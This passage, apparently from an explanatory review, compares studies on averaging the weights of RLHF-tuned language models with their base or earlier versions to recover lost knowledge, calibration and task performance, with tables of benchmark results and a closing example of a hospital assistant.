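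Replay was the only remedy that beat averaging on reading comprehension, but it did worse than averaging on common sense and translation. Similarly, InstructGPT's pretraining term fully restored performance on one reading test but not on translation. Even the largest replay set, about 1.6 billion tokens, was 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining (the paper gives 0.03%, which instead matches the size of the alignment data). A sample that small may contain very little text relevant to some skills.

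### Averaging only the early layers

Lin and colleagues next divided the model's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. When they averaged only layers 1 to 8, both the reward and the task scores were higher than the RLHF model's. This meets the test for inefficiency, because some of the loss from RLHF was not needed to reach its level of reward.

Their explanation is that early layers do work that every task needs, such as representing what words mean. The two models may use different clues to do this, and a model that can use both sets is less likely to fail. If each clue fails independently 20% of the time, both fail only 4% of the time. In their mathematical model, averaging helps most when two tasks are similar and the models rely on different clues, and it doesn't help when the tasks have nothing in common. The proof covers a very simple classifier, so the explanation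 is plausible for language models but not proven.

This led them to give each part of the network its own mixing share:

$$\theta^{[k]}_{\text{avg}}=\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]},\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k=\alpha$$

Here $k$ labels the part and $K$ is the number of parts, usually three. The researchers fixed the average share $\alpha$, then chose the individual shares that made high-reward answers most probable. This worked better than ordinary averaging. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra freedom led to overfitting.

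They also tested the method on two models that other developers had trained with DPO, one built on Mistral 7B and one on Gemma 7B. The win rate is how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's reply to a reference reply.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (Mistral) | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| The same, averaged | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
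| Zephyr 7B (Gemma) | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores rose, though some by so little that the change could be chance. The safest conclusion is that averaging recovered about a point in reading without making the replies worse. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't remove the tax completely.

The value of $\alpha$ behind these results is puzzling. The paper recommends 0.2, which by its own formula keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. It would be surprising if that preserved all the benefit of RLHF, so the paper may have swapped the two models in some places.

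Like the KL penalty, averaging with $\theta_0$ can't restore anything that instruction tuning had already removed.

### Mixing an assistant with its base model

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, instead averaged the weights of tuned models with those of their base models. For 18 open models, they varied the mixture from fully base to fully tuned in steps of one eighth. They tested each mixture on 21 standard language tasks, with solved examples in the prompt, and measured its chat quality by how often GPT-4o preferred its replies to those of an older GPT-4.

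The table shows seven of the models. The last column gives the difference in win rate, in percentage points, between the tuned model and the mixture that did best on the 21 tasks.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | Tuned share | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 25% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 50% | −15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 37.5% | −6.0 |
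| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.5% | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 75% | −1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 50% | −6.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0% | Not tested |

Tuning alone lowered the task score in nine of the 18 models and raised it in the other nine. None of the 18 did best when fully tuned, but this could be chance. If the nine settings tested for each model were equally good and differed only by noise, the same result would occur about 12% of the time. The size of the gains is more convincing, since 15 mixtures beat the better of their two parents by more than half a point.

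For most models, the mixture that did best on the tasks was noticeably worse at chat. However, the larger models could move partway back towards the base model before chat quality dropped. If the win rate was allowed to fall by at most 1% of its value, Llama 3 70B could improve its task score by 4.9%, to about 69.9, which is higher than the scores of both the base and tuned models. The tuned model's loss on these tasks was therefore not necessary for its chat quality.

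The gain was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.7%. İrsoy and colleagues suggest this may be because Meta had already averaged checkpoints when making it. If so, a newer assistant may include part of the remedy when it is released.

These tasks mostly call for short, exact answers, so tidier answers could account for some of the improvement. The results also don't show medicine or law separately.

### More accurate and better calibrated mixtures

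Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, come closer to domain depth because they used MMLU-Pro, whose questions cover 14 fields. They also measured calibration, to see whether averaging could repair the overconfidence that post-training often causes. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

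$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A model that is 93% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.53.

They mixed Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with their base versions, in steps of one tenth. These are the results for the two largest Gemma models:

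| Model | Tuned share | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| | 50% | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| | 90% | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| | 100% | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% (base) | 49.4 | 0.04 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| | 50% | 51.9 | 0.22 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| | 90% | 49.8 | 0.34 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
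| | 100% | 47.8 | 0.48 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

The equal mixtures beat both parent models on MMLU-Pro and had about half the tuned model's calibration error. But their IFEval scores fell by nearly 30 points, which is too large a drop in an assistant to justify a 4-point gain in knowledge.

Of the 90% mixtures, the 27B version lost 3 points on IFEval and none in maths, and its MMLU-Pro score was back at the base model's level. It therefore kept most of the gain in instruction following without a loss on MMLU-Pro. The 12B version recovered only part of its MMLU-Pro loss, but it lost less than a point on both IFEval and maths.

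Part of the MMLU-Pro loss may also come from the scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options and so can understate what a tuned model knows. If so, averaging could be restoring the expected answer format along with some knowledge.

The instruction-following scores for other models look unreliable. Two slightly different averaging formulas were used to make a Qwen2.5 7B mixture with a 60% tuned share. The resulting models scored 53.4 and 32.7 on IFEval but were within 0.6 points of each other on the other four tests. Models that similar are unlikely to differ so much on IFEval, so the researchers may have tested them with different chat templates. The same problem could explain why adding just 10% of the base model to Llama 3.1 8B cut its IFEval score from 73.0 to 39.2.

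Moving further from the base model doesn't produce a better assistant. When Hu and colleagues increased the difference between base and tuned Gemma 3 12B by 10%, the tuned model's IFEval score fell from 77.1 to 75.4. Doubling the difference reduced the score to 10.3 and removed nearly all of the model's ability in maths.

A developer who only needs better calibration can instead use temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme by a fixed amount. It requires labelled questions for each task, and it can't improve accuracy because the top answer stays the same.

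Averaging may also weaken safety training. On a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, the tuned Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4, its 90% mixture scored 58.2, and its base model scored 43.2. The test set-up could again explain some of this sudden drop, but anyone who used such a mixture would need to retest its refusals.

### When averaging fails

Harmon and colleagues averaged three pairs of 7B models and found that this did not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixtures of one pair, an ordinary Qwen2.5 assistant and the reasoning model OpenThinker3, often repeated words without reaching an answer. Depending on the proportions, these mixtures lost 28 or 33 points of what OpenThinker3 had got right and gained 4 or less.

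Mixing the same assistant with OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model, gave better results. With lucky guesses removed, the better mixture scored 67.3% on MMLU questions, compared with 66.1% for the assistant and 60.0% for OpenThinker.

The remaining pair matters most here because it was probably a base model and the assistant made from it, as in the work by Hu and colleagues. The paper labels the two models Qwen2.5 Base and Qwen2.5-Coder, but their starting accuracies match those of the Coder base model and the Coder assistant in seven of the eight categories that can be compared. The best of the pair's four mixtures lost 9.5 points relative to the assistant and gained 10.0. The other three lost more than they gained.

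Although the total was even, the results again differed by subject group. The best mixture scored 61.6% on the knowledge group, above both the base model (56.4%) and the assistant (52.5%). In maths it scored 45.0%, no better than the base model and far below the assistant's 58.9%.

*CapTrack* gives a more pessimistic result for specialised training. It trained general assistants further on legal data, then mixed each one's weights with those of its starting model. A larger share of the legally trained weights improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Allowing larger changes to the model when training with LoRA had the same two effects. This held across all three model families.

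Adding general data to the legal training set didn't solve the problem either. Compared with legal data alone, it reduced forgetting for some skills and increased it for others.

### Why the results differ

The distance between the two models' weights probably affects how well averaging works. Averaging picks a point on the straight line between the two sets of weights. If training has moved the weights only a little, every point on that line may be a working model. After a lot of training, the line may pass through settings that work for neither task, which would fit the garbled text from the OpenThinker3 mixtures. Harmon and colleagues suspect this too. They also suggest that two models may be too few to average, but İrsoy and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had good results with two. A direct test would be to measure the distance between each pair and check whether it predicts how well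 the mixture works.

Which skills were tested explains more of the disagreement. Averaging did best on skills both parents already had to a similar degree, such as answering MMLU-Pro questions or doing short tasks from examples. It did worst on skills one parent had recently gained, such as following precise constraints or, in *CapTrack*, handling legal tasks. Mixing in a model without the new skill weakens it, as Lin and colleagues' theory would predict, because two models can pool their clues only if both have useful ones.

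Averaging two existing models is a poor way to measure the best possible trade-off between instruction following and depth. It can only produce models on the line between those two, and a different training run might produce a better model elsewhere. A steep loss along that line therefore doesn't prove that the skills conflict.

Another option is to change the training itself. Training on a model's own samples can help by limiting its KL divergence from the starting model, but Lin and colleagues' experiment shows that this isn't enough. Their rejection sampling used new answers from the model itself in every round, and performance on reading and translation still declined. Training on the best of 32 answers for ten rounds can move a model far from where it started, even if each round changes it only slightly.

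For a hospital with an open assistant and its base model, averaging the two models' weights is still worth trying because it takes very little compute. The hospital should start with a small share of the base model, perhaps 10%, then choose the mixture on one set of dosing questions and test it on another. It should also check instruction following and refusals. If the assistant's skill at dosing comes from specialised medical training, mixing in an older model will probably remove some of that skill.
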